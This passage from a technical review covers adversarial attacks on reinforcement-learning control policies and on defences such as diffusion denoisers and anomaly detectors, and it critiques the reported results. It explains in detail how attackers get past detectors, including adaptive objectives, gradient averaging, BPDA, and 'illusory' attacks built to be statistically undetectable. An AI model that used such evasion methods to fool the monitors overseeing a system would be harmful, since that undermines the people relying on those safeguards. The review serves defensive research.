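Learned codebooks added 11 points on average. The smoothness penalty did much better on Hopper and Ant, and combining the two worked best in every environment except the pendulum. Gains were smaller for policies trained on recorded data, at 8 points on Walker2d and 2 to 3 on Hopper and Ant, probably because the codebooks fitted the recorded runs better than the policy's own runs.

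In Pong, quantisation kept an ordinary DQN agent's score at 20.4 under a gradient attack with a budget of 5/255, but the score fell to −20.3 at 10/255. An agent that combined quantisation with RADIAL, a robust training method, scored the maximum of 21 at both budgets. With RADIAL alone, the score at 10/255 was −20.8.

The method adds little computation. It increased SAC's training time by 5%, whereas the smoothness penalty increased it by 48%. At run time, a Walker2d policy compares each of 17 readings with 8 values, which is negligible work compared with hundreds of passes through a network. But the method cannot protect a policy already trained on ordinary observations.

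Luu and colleagues also argue that a learned denoiser, being a neural network, gives an attacker a new target for gradient attacks, while rounding has no useful gradient. But an attacker could treat the rounding step as if it passed gradients straight through, as they do to train their codebooks.

### Sensors that are wrong all day

A denoiser relies on inconsistencies between consecutive steps, and persistent sensor errors of the kind that GRAD addresses produce few of them. Ada and colleagues study the case where each observation equals the true state plus an offset that stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes. Within an episode, the observed movement is correct even though the observed position is wrong.

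The FORL method uses a diffusion model that takes as input only the recent actions and the changes between successive observations, not the observations themselves. A constant offset in the observations cancels out of those changes. If an agent in a maze moves north three steps and then can't go any further, it must have started three steps south of a wall. Several places may fit, so the model generates many candidate positions. The variety of a diffusion model's samples is useful here, because averaging the candidates would give a position far from any of them.

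To choose among the candidates, FORL uses Lag-Llama, a general-purpose forecasting model, to predict the current offset from past ones. It subtracts a range of predicted offsets from the observation, and for each coordinate it keeps the result closest to any candidate. If the subtraction gives x values of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.9, and the diffusion model's candidates are 0.5, 2.8 and 5.1, FORL uses 2.9.

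Ada and colleagues took the offsets from real-world time series and included DMBP as a comparison. Since DMBP was not designed for constant offsets, they first subtracted the average forecast and then used DMBP to denoise what remained. They tried several of its noise settings and reported the best for each task. All the agents in the table use the same diffusion-based policy, and higher scores are better.

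| Task | No correction | Forecast only | Forecast, then DMBP | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, medium | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Maze, large | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
| Ant in a medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| Ant in a large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Kitchen robot | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

Adding DMBP to the forecast raised the average only from 26.9 to 27.6, while FORL averaged 48.8. An error that persists for the whole episode fits DMBP's history as well as the true values do, so DMBP corrects little. Visual foresight had the same weakness and missed attacks that added the same pattern to every frame.

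As it stands, FORL does not defend against an attacker. It assumes that past offsets eventually become known, and its diffusion model relies on the changes between observations, which an attacker could corrupt by altering each step separately. Without any past offsets, the diffusion model alone did about as well as the forecasting methods that had them. FORL also worked better with a robust policy. In the large maze, replacing the standard policy with RORL raised FORL's average score from 38.8 to 71.9, although RORL without correction scored only 2.8. A robust policy can tolerate the errors left by a good estimator, but not an observed position that is badly wrong.

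DMBP assumes that its recordings are clean, so *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from a team that includes both of DMBP's creators, uses diffusion to repair corrupted recordings before training. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) cites DMBP alongside research on compact descriptions of a state that keep only what is needed to choose an action. With such a description, a denoiser would not have to restore coordinates that the policy ignores.

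### Denoising always or only after an alarm

An always-on denoiser needs no alarm threshold and cannot miss an attack in the way a detector can, but it lowers performance on clean observations. Without an attack, the full DP-DQN scored 19.9 in Pong, where DQN scored 21, and 28.8 in Freeway, where DQN scored 34, though its cautious policy may account for part of the loss. DMBP's main results don't include a denoised policy with no noise at all, which would show the loss most clearly, but the tests with mild disturbances hint at it. On Walker2d's expert recordings, random noise reduced one policy's score from 108.8 to 97.6, and adding the denoiser reduced it slightly further, to 94.3. Xiong and colleagues' policies, with a detector in front of the denoiser, kept 91% to 100% of their clean return.

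Defenses without a detector also need tuning. DMBP's user must choose a starting step that matches the size of the disturbance, and Ada and colleagues found that the best noise setting ranged from 0.05 to 0.5 depending on the task. A defender who does not know whether an attack is under way can hardly know how large it is, though a detector's reconstruction error might give a rough estimate.

A detector could also reduce error accumulation. DMBP's history contains only its own estimates, even after a long stretch of accurate readings. With a detector, observations that raised no alarm could enter the history directly, so the denoiser would have true values to work from when an attack begins. But any perturbed observation the detector missed would also enter the history, and the denoiser would treat it as accurate.

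The amount of computation depends on how often attacks occur. If alarms are rare, a robot that runs the diffusion model only after an alarm saves nearly all of the computation and energy. It still needs equally fast hardware, because the estimate must be ready within the same 8 milliseconds after an alarm.

None of these experiments tested the same denoiser and policy both with and without a detector, so the choice rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A detector seems worth its occasional mistakes for a robot that is seldom attacked and has to perform well the rest of the time. If the sensors are always noisy, the detector would flag nearly every step and add little.

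## Attackers who know about the defence

In the results given so far for Xiong and colleagues' defence, the attackers chose their perturbations as if the policy would receive them directly. An attacker who learns about the detector and denoiser, for example by obtaining a copy of the software, can look for perturbations that get past them. If such perturbations succeed, the defence protects a robot only as long as its design stays secret.

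### Two paths to the policy

An altered observation ô leads to the action π(ô) if it raises no alarm and to π(den(ô)) if it does. The attacker can use either path. In the two-number example, the policy is a = 4x − 3y, the true observation is (0.4, 0.2) and the attack budget is 0.1. The unaware Q-function attack sends (0.3, 0.3) to lower the action from 1 to 0.3. That observation differs from its reconstruction by 0.12, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.04, so it sets off the alarm.

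An attacker who knows about the defence can send (0.3, 0.2) instead. The largest reconstruction error is then exactly 0.04, which is not enough to set off the alarm, and the action falls to 0.6. The attacker could also set off the alarm and look for the observation that the denoiser handles worst. If the denoiser's estimate can be wrong by 0.03 in each coordinate, the action falls no lower than 0.79. With the earlier value function, staying under the threshold lowers the action's value from −0.25 to −0.81, and going through the denoiser lowers it to −0.50. A better denoiser would not help here, because the best attack never reaches it.

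A test therefore has to target the detector, the denoiser and the policy together, and it has to cover more than one step because both GRUs have memory. A small perturbation can change what the detector predicts next, so an attacker might shift a reading gradually to avoid the alarm that a sudden jump would cause. One way to search for such attacks is to train the optimal attack's adversary against the whole defended system as a single policy. This takes many episodes but needs no gradients.

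### Xiong and colleagues' adaptive test

Xiong and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence by repeating the four attacks on all ten policies with a term added to the attacker's objective, meant to keep the detector from raising an alarm. The defended policies' returns changed by between −28% (Ant TD3) and +63% (Hopper TD3) compared with the original attacks, and rose in 23 of the 40 cases.

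Apart from chance variation between episodes, the return under a competent adaptive attack can't be higher than under an unaware one, because an attacker who knows about the defence can also compute the unaware perturbation and use whichever does more harm. Yet the return was higher under the adaptive attack in 23 of the 40 cases. If the two kinds of attack had been equally strong, chance alone would have made it higher in about 20, which suggests that the attackers gained almost nothing from their knowledge.

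Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 63% rise. When attackers did not know about the defence, the defended Hopper TD3 policy earned 2,219 under the opposite attack and at least 2,814 under each of the others. Its clean return is 3,607. A 63% rise from 2,814 or more would put its return at least a quarter above the clean return, so the rise was probably from 2,219 to about 3,617. If so, the attacker who knew about the defence did no measurable harm.

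Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to the defence's randomness and the attacker's competing goals. The detector and the denoiser both draw a random code at each step, so the attacker cannot predict their exact output. The attacker also has to lower the return and avoid detection with the same perturbation. Both make the attack harder, but neither explains why an attacker who knows about the defence would do worse than one who doesn't, since the same unaware attack is available to both. An attacker can also average over the randomness, and can reduce the conflict between goals by solving the two paths separately and choosing the more harmful result. It is more likely that the attack was poorly optimised.

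The paper's two descriptions of the attack also disagree. In the main text, the attacker lowers ‖det(o) − o‖∞, where det(o) is the detector's reconstruction. This makes sense if o stands for the observation that the detector receives. In Appendix B, the attacker *maximises* ‖det(ô) − o‖∞, where o is the true observation. This would tend to cause an alarm. Because ô is within ε of o,

‖det(ô) − ô‖∞ ≥ ‖det(ô) − o‖∞ − ε

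With Hopper's budget of 0.075 and the illustrative threshold of 0.04, the detector is certain to raise an alarm once the reconstruction is more than 0.115 from the true observation. The appendix's version may only be a misprint, but if the experiments used it, the attackers were sending their own perturbations to the denoiser, which could explain why so many returns rose. The defence's code is on GitHub under the account ZikangXiong, so other researchers can check which version it contains and run a stronger attack.

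### What happened to defences for image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers met the same problem earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors of altered images that they examined, usually by writing a new attack objective that included the detector. Several of these detectors had worked well against attackers who ignored them.

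In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner turned to defences that seemed strong because gradient attacks failed against them. Seven of the nine they studied had made the gradients useless without removing the harmful perturbations. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Two of their techniques apply directly to the defences described here:

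- *Expectation over transformation* deals with randomness. The attacker runs the defence many times on the same input, averages the gradients and follows the average. Averaging 100 runs reduces the random error in the gradient to a tenth. For Xiong and colleagues' defence, each run is just one pass through a small network.
- *Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces the difficult step with a simple one when computing gradients. As *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, BPDA suits defences that clean an input because their output should be close to the clean input. The attack on vector quantisation that passes gradients straight through the rounding step is of the same kind.

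By 2020, most inventors of new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues studied thirteen defences tested this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and broke or greatly weakened all of them. The inventors' own attacks had often failed because the attack objective was badly chosen or needlessly complicated. Xiong and colleagues' test may have had the same problem.

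Detection is not an easy way around the difficulty either. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Tramèr proved that a good detector can be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts every clean image and rejects every altered image within ε that the classifier gets wrong. A new classifier can then withstand attacks of size ε/2:

1. Take the received image and search everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts.
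2. Return the class of the image found.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within range. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector would have rejected it if its class were wrong. The search is far too slow to use, hence the "nearly" in the title, but it shows that a claim of near-perfect detection is also a claim about robust classification. For most of the detectors Tramèr examined, the implied robustness was far beyond anything researchers had achieved, so the detection claims were probably wrong.

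The same argument works for a control policy if the detector's memory is fixed and "wrong class" becomes "harmful action". A detector that caught every harmful perturbation of a Humanoid observation at a budget of 0.15 would imply that a slow but robust policy exists at 0.075. Such a policy is more plausible than the image classifiers the argument implies, because SA-PPO's Humanoid policy kept over 90% of its return at 0.075, if the two papers use the same units. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Xiong and colleagues' low missed-attack rates, but it suggests that achieving such rates against every attack would be about as hard as robust control itself.

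### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

An image purifier cleans a picture before it is classified, just as DP-DQN cleans an observation before choosing an action. Diffusion purifiers are hard to test because computing an exact gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and because each run uses different random noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes the concern that this randomness hides useful gradients and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

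Researchers have since developed better tests. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) analysed the existing methods and recommended a more reliable procedure. *DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by computing the gradient one segment of the denoising process at a time, and adds a loss that disturbs the intermediate images as well as the final one. It outperformed earlier adaptive attacks "by a large margin". The loss worked better when applied throughout the process than when applied only at the beginning or the end.

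*ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, using the full gradient, many attack steps and averages over many random runs. With 100 denoising steps, a classifier protected by DiffPure correctly classified 90.5% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked ones. The DiffPure paper had reported roughly 70% for attacked images in 2022. The purifier still gives considerable protection, since a strong attack usually reduces an undefended classifier's accuracy to nearly zero, but much of its apparent robustness came from weak tests.

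*ADBM* also compared running the reverse process with DDPM, the standard method, which adds fresh noise at each step, and with DDIM, which normally does not. DDIM's robust accuracy was 41.2%, less than five percentage points lower than DDPM's. The two methods differ in other ways too, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that randomness in the reverse steps provides most of the protection. Adding more noise at the start steadily raised robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images. DMBP's user faces the same trade-off when choosing a starting step.

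Averaging can fail when different random runs of a purifier require quite different perturbations, because the average may not work against any of them. *DiffHammer* (2024) addresses this by concentrating on the runs that are easiest to attack. It also counts repeated attempts, because an attacker who fails against one random draw can submit the same image again. This risk applies to robots, since an attacker gets a new draw at every control step and may need only a few successes to make a hopper fall.

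### The attacker in DMBP's tests

In Yang and Xu's tests of DMBP, the diffusion denoiser for robot observations, the attack was adaptive but its search was very weak. The attacker ran 20 random perturbations through the denoiser and picked the worst.

Picking the best of 20 random perturbations is a weak attack. Against a linear policy with equally weighted inputs, it would typically achieve a little over a third of the largest possible change in the action for Hopper's 11 inputs, and about 30% for the 17 inputs of HalfCheetah or Walker2d. The share falls as the number of inputs grows. The exact figures would differ for a real policy and denoiser, which are not linear, but 20 perturbations are too few to cover a box with 11 or 17 dimensions.

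A gradient attack on DMBP looks feasible. The denoiser uses at most ten diffusion steps and a small network, so computing an exact gradient takes far less memory than it would for an image purifier. Averaging 50 denoising runs also makes DMBP's output easier for an attacker to predict. DMBP's scores of 60 to 90 under attack are therefore better read as its performance against moderate disturbances than as its worst-case performance.

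### Illusory attacks

Each of these attacks targets a particular defence. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked instead which attacks would be impossible to detect. A detector can use only the observations the policy receives and the actions it takes. If these have the same probabilities with and without an attack, no detector can tell whether an attack is happening.

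Let P be the distribution of whole observed trajectories without an attack, and P_ν the distribution under attack ν. An *ε-illusory attack* is the one that lowers the return most while satisfying

D_KL(P ‖ P_ν) ≤ ε

Here ε limits detectability, unlike the attack budget. A *perfect illusory attack* changes some observations but has a divergence of zero.

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step task. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the expected return from 1 to 0. But the agent then sees A two thirds of the time instead of one third, and would notice this over many episodes. The perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B. The agent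 therefore sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The expected return is 1/6, so the attack does slightly less damage but is undetectable.

The divergence limits every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. If a detector raises a false alarm in a share α of clean episodes and detects a share p of attacked ones, then

α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)) ≤ D_KL(P ‖ P_ν)

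If the divergence is zero, the detector flags attacked episodes exactly as often as clean ones. With a divergence of 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the detector can catch at most about 17% of attacked episodes. Evidence accumulates if the attacker continues, so over ten independent episodes the total divergence is 1 and the limit rises to about 69%. A perfect illusory attack has zero divergence in every episode, so it never becomes easier to detect.

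For robots, Franzmeyer and colleagues carried out the perfect attack by replacing the policy's observations with simulated ones. The attacker first replaces the initial observation with its mirror image around the average starting position, which is just as likely to occur. From then on, the attacker feeds the policy's actions into a simulator and shows the policy the results. The policy controls the simulated robot well, but the real robot receives torques intended for a robot in a different position. A denoiser would not help, because it has learned to accept observations like these.

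The ε-illusory attack has a limited budget, so its false observations must stay close to the true ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for inconsistent observations. The penalty is the squared difference between each false observation and the one that the laws of motion predict from the previous false observation and the last action. Its weight rises when the observations become too inconsistent and falls when there is room to do more harm.

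The attacks were tested against PEDM, the transition-model detector that did well in the 2026 benchmarks. In these tests, PEDM raised alarms in about 3% of clean episodes. The policies were trained with ordinary PPO, and episodes lasted at most 300 steps, so the returns are lower than in the other MuJoCo tables. The budget limits the total Euclidean length of the perturbation, measured after the observations are rescaled. The learned adversary is the optimal attack from 2021.

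| Attack | Budget | HalfCheetah: episodes flagged | HalfCheetah: return | Hopper: episodes flagged | Hopper: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.1% | 2,595 | 2.8% | 958 |
| Learned adversary | 0.05 | 100% | −1,571 | 87.4% | 144 |
| ε-illusory | 0.05 | 0% | −181 | 0% | 209 |
| Learned adversary | 0.2 | 100% | −1,644 | 95.6% | −762 |
| ε-illusory | 0.2 | 0% | −241 | 1.6% | −261 |
| Perfect illusory | 1 | 2.9% | 6 | 3.1% | 679 |

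PEDM detected the ordinary adversary in most or all episodes but almost never detected the ε-illusory attack, which still wiped out HalfCheetah's return and most of Hopper's. At the smaller budget, the ε-illusory attack reduced Hopper's return about as much as the ordinary adversary did, given how much the returns varied. PEDM flagged the perfect attack about as often as it flagged clean episodes, as the theory requires. That attack did much less damage on Hopper, perhaps because Hopper's starting positions vary so little that the real and imaginary robots begin almost alike.

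The ε-illusory attack caused fewer alarms than running without an attack. Its observations may have followed the predicted movement too closely, in which case a detector that also flagged unusually predictable readings might catch it. The results for this attack apply to PEDM, not to detectors in general. Hopper and HalfCheetah follow fixed laws of motion, so a detector with an exact simulator and no sensor noise could in principle flag any observation that did not follow from the previous one, and only the perfect attack would escape it. Real sensors are noisy, which makes attacks harder to detect.

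People also had trouble detecting these attacks. Ten graduate students watched short videos of two simpler balancing tasks. They judged 34% of the clean sequences suspicious, compared with 32% of the ε-illusory ones and 81% of those from the ordinary adversary.

The attacks require a lot of the attacker. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their attackers the environment's transition function, and training the ε-illusory attack took 20 hours on the harder tasks, compared with 12 for the ordinary adversary. The perfect attack also needs complete control of the observations from the first step. A defender with a single trustworthy reading, perhaps from a sensor on a separate connection, could detect the attack by comparing that reading with the imaginary world. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the hardware and the observation channels as well as improving detectors.

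### SHIFT: false images that look real

Perfectly consistent false observations are harder to produce for camera images, because the attacker has to draw a believable scene. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to draw such scenes in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their attack, SHIFT, removes a pedestrian from a crossing or moves the ball in Pong. It defeats the DP-DQN defence, which Sun and Zheng, two of the four researchers, had built earlier.

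They argue that ordinary pixel attacks fail against diffusion denoisers because they hardly ever change what an image means. An attack with a budget of 15/255 covers a street scene in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were, so the denoiser only has to remove the noise. SHIFT has no limit on individual pixels. It generates each false image in five denoising steps, with three influences on the result:

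1. The diffusion model has learned from clean runs to generate the next image from the last four images and actions, so its output fits the history.
2. The gradient of Q(s, π(s̃)) pushes the image s̃ towards one that makes the policy choose a bad action in the true state s.
3. An autoencoder trained on clean images pushes the result back towards images that it can reconstruct well.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so most of the scene stays correct, but an object may suddenly vanish. SHIFT-I uses the false history that the agent has already seen, so it builds an imaginary trajectory, much like an illusory attack. The researchers describe a trade-off between changing the meaning of an image, fitting the observed history and staying close to the truth. In their view, existing attacks achieve only two of the three. SHIFT-O fits the observed history somewhat less well,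 and SHIFT-I can move so far from the truth that one true image would expose it.

The next table shows the returns of DQN agents protected by DMBP, which the researchers adapted to images. The attacker perturbs the observations either at every step or only at the 25% of steps where the agent's choice matters most.

| Task | No attack | SHIFT-O, every step | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-I, every step | SHIFT-I, 25% |
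|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −14.0 | −9.8 | −20.6 | −20.2 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −184.8 | 65.4 | −302.0 | −256.2 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.4 |

In Freeway, DMBP scored 22.0 and 19.2 points under the two attacks that perturbed every step. An agent that always walks forward earns about as much, so the protected agent gained essentially nothing from its observations. DP-DQN scored 21.8 and 10.6 under the same attacks.

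The 25% columns are not comparable between the two versions, because SHIFT-O shows the agent true images between strikes, while SHIFT-I continues to show generated ones. SHIFT-I does not push these images towards a bad action, but it needs them because a true image would break the illusion. Under SHIFT-I the agent therefore sees false images almost all the time, which helps explain why the attack weakens so little at 25%. SHIFT-O is the fairer test of an attacker with limited access, and at 25% it did little damage in Freeway and Doom.

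### How hard SHIFT is to detect

Sun and colleagues measured how well an autoencoder could reconstruct the images that attackers showed to a DP-DQN agent in Freeway. A lower reconstruction error means an image looks more like clean data.

| Attack | Return | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.45 |
| Gradient attack, 15/255 | 29.0 | 4.36 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 6.06 |
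| SHIFT-O, every step | 21.8 | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I, every step | 10.6 | 1.05 |

SHIFT's errors were less than a third of those from even the weakest pixel attack. But SHIFT uses this autoencoder to improve its images, so the test favours SHIFT. A detector that the attacker had not used would measure realism better.

The researchers also tried two detectors that look for unusual changes between consecutive images. Both missed SHIFT, but they also missed a one-degree rotation of the whole image, so they are not demanding tests. A third detector, DIRE, recognises images made by diffusion models. It flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames but under 5% of SHIFT's. It was not trained on SHIFT images, but a defender who expected the attack could add them to the training data. The experiments did not include a recurrent detector such as Xiong and colleagues' GRU-VAE, which should be better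 at detecting when a pedestrian suddenly disappears.

SHIFT needs about 0.2 seconds per image on a high-end graphics card. The researchers consider this fast enough for real-time use, but it allows only five images a second. That is too slow for an agent that acts 15 times a second, and a robot like Hopper would take 25 control steps before the first false observation was ready.

### From images to sensor readings

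SHIFT's main results concern agents that take images as input and choose from a short list of actions. One appendix test, closer to robot control, uses Highway, a driving task with continuous actions, and a PPO policy with and without DMBP. The comparison attack is Maximal Action Difference, a version of the opposite attack.

| Attack | PPO | PPO with DMBP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 22.5 |
| Maximal Action Difference | 2.7 | 16.8 |
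| SHIFT-O, every step | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| SHIFT-O, 25% of steps | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| SHIFT-I, every step | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| SHIFT-I, 25% of steps | 2.6 | 3.8 |

DMBP recovered most of the return lost to the ordinary attack but very little of the return lost to SHIFT when it was applied at every step. Continuous actions therefore do not protect a policy from SHIFT. The description of the test does not specify whether the policy saw images or a list of positions and speeds, so it is unclear whether SHIFT works on sensor readings.

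Attacking a robot's sensors may be easier than attacking images in some ways and harder in others. An image attacker has to exceed the usual limit on pixel changes to create a believable false scene. Observations in Hopper and HalfCheetah contain only 11 and 17 numbers, and many believable alternatives lie within the limit, since a slightly different joint angle is usually also a possible one. The attacker can also get consistent readings from a physics simulator instead of an image generator, and a trained adversary needs only one pass through a small network. Franzmeyer and colleagues' results on these two tasks are therefore more relevant to Xiong and colleagues' defence than SHIFT's are.

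A strict budget does, however, limit how long an attacker can hide a fall from the policy. Suppose that Hopper's budget of 0.075 applies to tilt in radians. As the torso approaches the limit of 0.2, the attacker can make it look no more upright than 0.125. The policy still sees a serious lean and can try to correct it, whereas an attacker without a budget could show an upright robot until it fell. Physical laws also connect the readings, so a false angle has to agree with the reported angular velocity at the next step. A denoiser that learned these connections could narrow the attacker's choices further, but the ε-illusory attack was trained to keep its false readings consistent with them. Neither Franzmeyer and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested their attacks against a recurrent denoiser for sensor readings.

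## Cost and effectiveness compared with adversarial training

Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA, a 2021 method that alternates between training a policy and training an attacker. The table gives each policy's return without an attack, its average return over the four attacks, and its return under the most harmful of the four.

| Task | ATLA | Defended TD3 | Defended PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
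| Hopper | 3,220 / 2,192 / 1,761 | 3,506 / 2,912 / 2,219 | 3,201 / 3,001 / 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 3,819 / 1,988 / 1,430 | 4,712 / 4,411 / 4,005 | 3,980 / 2,414 / 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,294 / 5,104 / 4,617 | 8,935 / 8,607 / 8,174 | 7,634 / 4,644 / 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,313 / 4,310 / 3,765 | 5,804 / 3,298 / 2,137 | 5,538 / 4,129 / 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 4,108 / 3,311 / 2,719 | 5,438 / 4,786 / 4,042 | 4,429 / 2,999 / 1,695 |

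The defended policies beat ATLA's average return under attack in six of ten comparisons and its lowest return in five, which Xiong and colleagues describe as comparable performance. But most of the wins come from the defended TD3 policies, which beat ATLA on four of the five tasks by either measure. The defended PPO policies beat it on two tasks by average return and only on Hopper by lowest return.

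Both PPO results on Walker2d are weak evidence. The defended policy's lowest return is 37 points below ATLA's, which means little without a measure of variation. Its higher average depends on the 4,737 points it earned under the Q-function attack, which had barely lowered the undefended policy's return. Across the other three attacks, it averages 1,640.

### Which comparisons are fair

Zhang and colleagues trained all their ATLA policies with PPO, so the PPO column gives the direct comparison. Differences in the TD3 column also reflect the choice of algorithm. On HalfCheetah without an attack, the undefended TD3 policy earns 9,790 points, compared with 6,294 for ATLA. That higher score still matters to someone who already has a good TD3 policy, because they can put a detector and denoiser in front of it. ATLA was limited to algorithms like PPO, so the off-policy method from 2025 would be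 a fairer comparison for TD3.

Xiong and colleagues seem to have tested the original ATLA policies. They say their ATLA returns come from the 2021 paper's policies, and on the four tasks used in both papers, the clean returns are within about 2% of those published for ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty.

The Walker2d comparison is a problem because Zhang and colleagues trained the ATLA policy for a budget of 0.05, but Xiong and colleagues attacked it at 0.1 and don't mention retraining it. Its clean return of 3,819 is close to the 3,842 in the original paper, which suggests that they did not. Its lowest return was 3,239 at the budget it was trained for and 1,430 at the larger one. The denoiser, however, was presumably trained on perturbations of the larger size. Without Walker2d, the defended PPO policies beat ATLA on one task in four by either measure.

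The 2021 paper doesn't cover Humanoid, and Xiong and colleagues don't explain how they obtained an ATLA policy for it. Without an attack, that policy earns a lower reward than their ordinary PPO policy (4,108 versus 4,568). The Humanoid policy trained with the smoothness penalty in 2020 earned 6,074 under the strongest attack, though at half the attack budget, so ATLA may not be the strongest baseline for this task.

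ATLA's lowest return on Ant, 3,765, exactly matches the figure in the 2021 paper, but Xiong and colleagues list it under the Q-function attack, while the 2021 paper reports it for the learned adversary. If they took the number from that paper, it comes from an attacker that altered every observation, whereas the defended policies faced attacks only at selected steps.

The difference in what the attackers knew is more serious. The attacks on the defended policies ignored the detector and denoiser, whereas any attack on an ATLA policy is an attack on the complete defence, because ATLA has no separate components to ignore. Some attacks were also run in a version that took the detector and denoiser into account. Using the lower return from the two versions of each attack leaves all the win counts unchanged, but the aware versions were probably too weak to settle whether the attackers' knowledge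 affects the comparison.

The units of Xiong and colleagues' perturbation budgets are unclear. This could also affect the comparison, because the same ε may have allowed larger perturbations against one defence than the other.

### Returns as a share of clean performance

Dividing each return under attack by the policy's own clean return removes most of the difference between algorithms. For the defended policies, the clean return is that of the original, undefended policy. Each cell shows the average share of the clean return kept under attack, then the lowest share.

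| Task | ATLA | Defended TD3 | Defended PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 68% / 55% | 81% / 62% | 94% / 82% |
| Walker2d | 52% / 37% | 93% / 85% | 60% / 35% |
| HalfCheetah | 81% / 73% | 88% / 83% | 58% / 47% |
| Ant | 81% / 71% | 57% / 37% | 72% / 18% |
| Humanoid | 81% / 66% | 87% / 73% | 66% / 37% |
| Mean | 73% / 61% | 81% / 68% | 70% / 44% |

Measured by the share of clean return kept under attack, every comparison has the same winner as before, so TD3's lead is not simply a result of its higher clean returns. The margins change, however. On HalfCheetah, the defended TD3 policy's average return under attack is 69% higher than ATLA's, but it keeps 88% of its clean return and ATLA keeps 81%. For PPO, the two defences keep similar shares on average, 70% and 73%, while ATLA does much better in the worst case.

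*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) scores robustness in much the same way. A Hopper policy trained with the smoothness penalty earned a reward of 3,518 without an attack and 1,286 under the strongest of six attacks. Its score was −0.634, meaning it lost 63% of its reward.

The share of clean return kept under attack favours policies with low clean returns. Even a policy that ignores its observations would keep 100%. In the 2021 experiments on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO kept 83% and the strongest version of ATLA kept 78%. But SA-PPO's clean return was only 3,632, so it earned 3,028 under attack, while ATLA earned 4,806.

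The measure also does not count the return that ATLA loses even without an attack. If both defences' returns on HalfCheetah are measured as shares of the clean return of Xiong and colleagues' ordinary PPO policy, ATLA's average share falls from 81% to 63%, and its lead over the defended PPO policy shrinks from more than 20 percentage points to about 6.

### How common attacks would have to be

Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their clean return. ATLA's clean returns range from 78% of the ordinary PPO policy's on HalfCheetah to 100% on Hopper. The HalfCheetah figure overstates the loss from ATLA, because Xiong and colleagues' ordinary PPO policy scored 8,069 points, against 7,117 for the one in the 2021 paper. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap between ATLA and their PPO policy. In Xiong and colleagues' table, every defended policy beat ATLA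 without an attack except the Hopper PPO policy, which trailed by an insignificant 19 points, although they write that all of them did.

Robust training can reduce clean return by much more than this. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested controllers that have to avoid unsafe behaviour, which the simulator counts as a safety cost. On a drone task, the adversarially trained controller had a clean return of 553, against 1,137 for the ordinary controller. On a driving task, adversarial training reduced the safety cost under random perturbations from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but this robustness did not carry over to the paper's own attack, which raised the safety cost to between 65 and 72.

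Whether a higher clean return makes up for a lower return under attack depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker strikes in a share p of episodes, the expected return is

(1 − p) × clean return + p × return under attack

On HalfCheetah, the defended PPO policy earns 1,340 points more than ATLA without an attack and 460 fewer under an average attack. ATLA is therefore the better choice only if the probability of an attack, p, exceeds 1,340/(1,340 + 460), or 74%. The table gives this break-even point for each PPO policy.

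| Task | Average attack | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Defended policy ahead, except for a 19-point deficit without attacks | Same |
| Walker2d | Defended policy always ahead | 81% |
| HalfCheetah | 74% | 61% |
| Ant | 55% | 8% |
| Humanoid | 51% | 24% |

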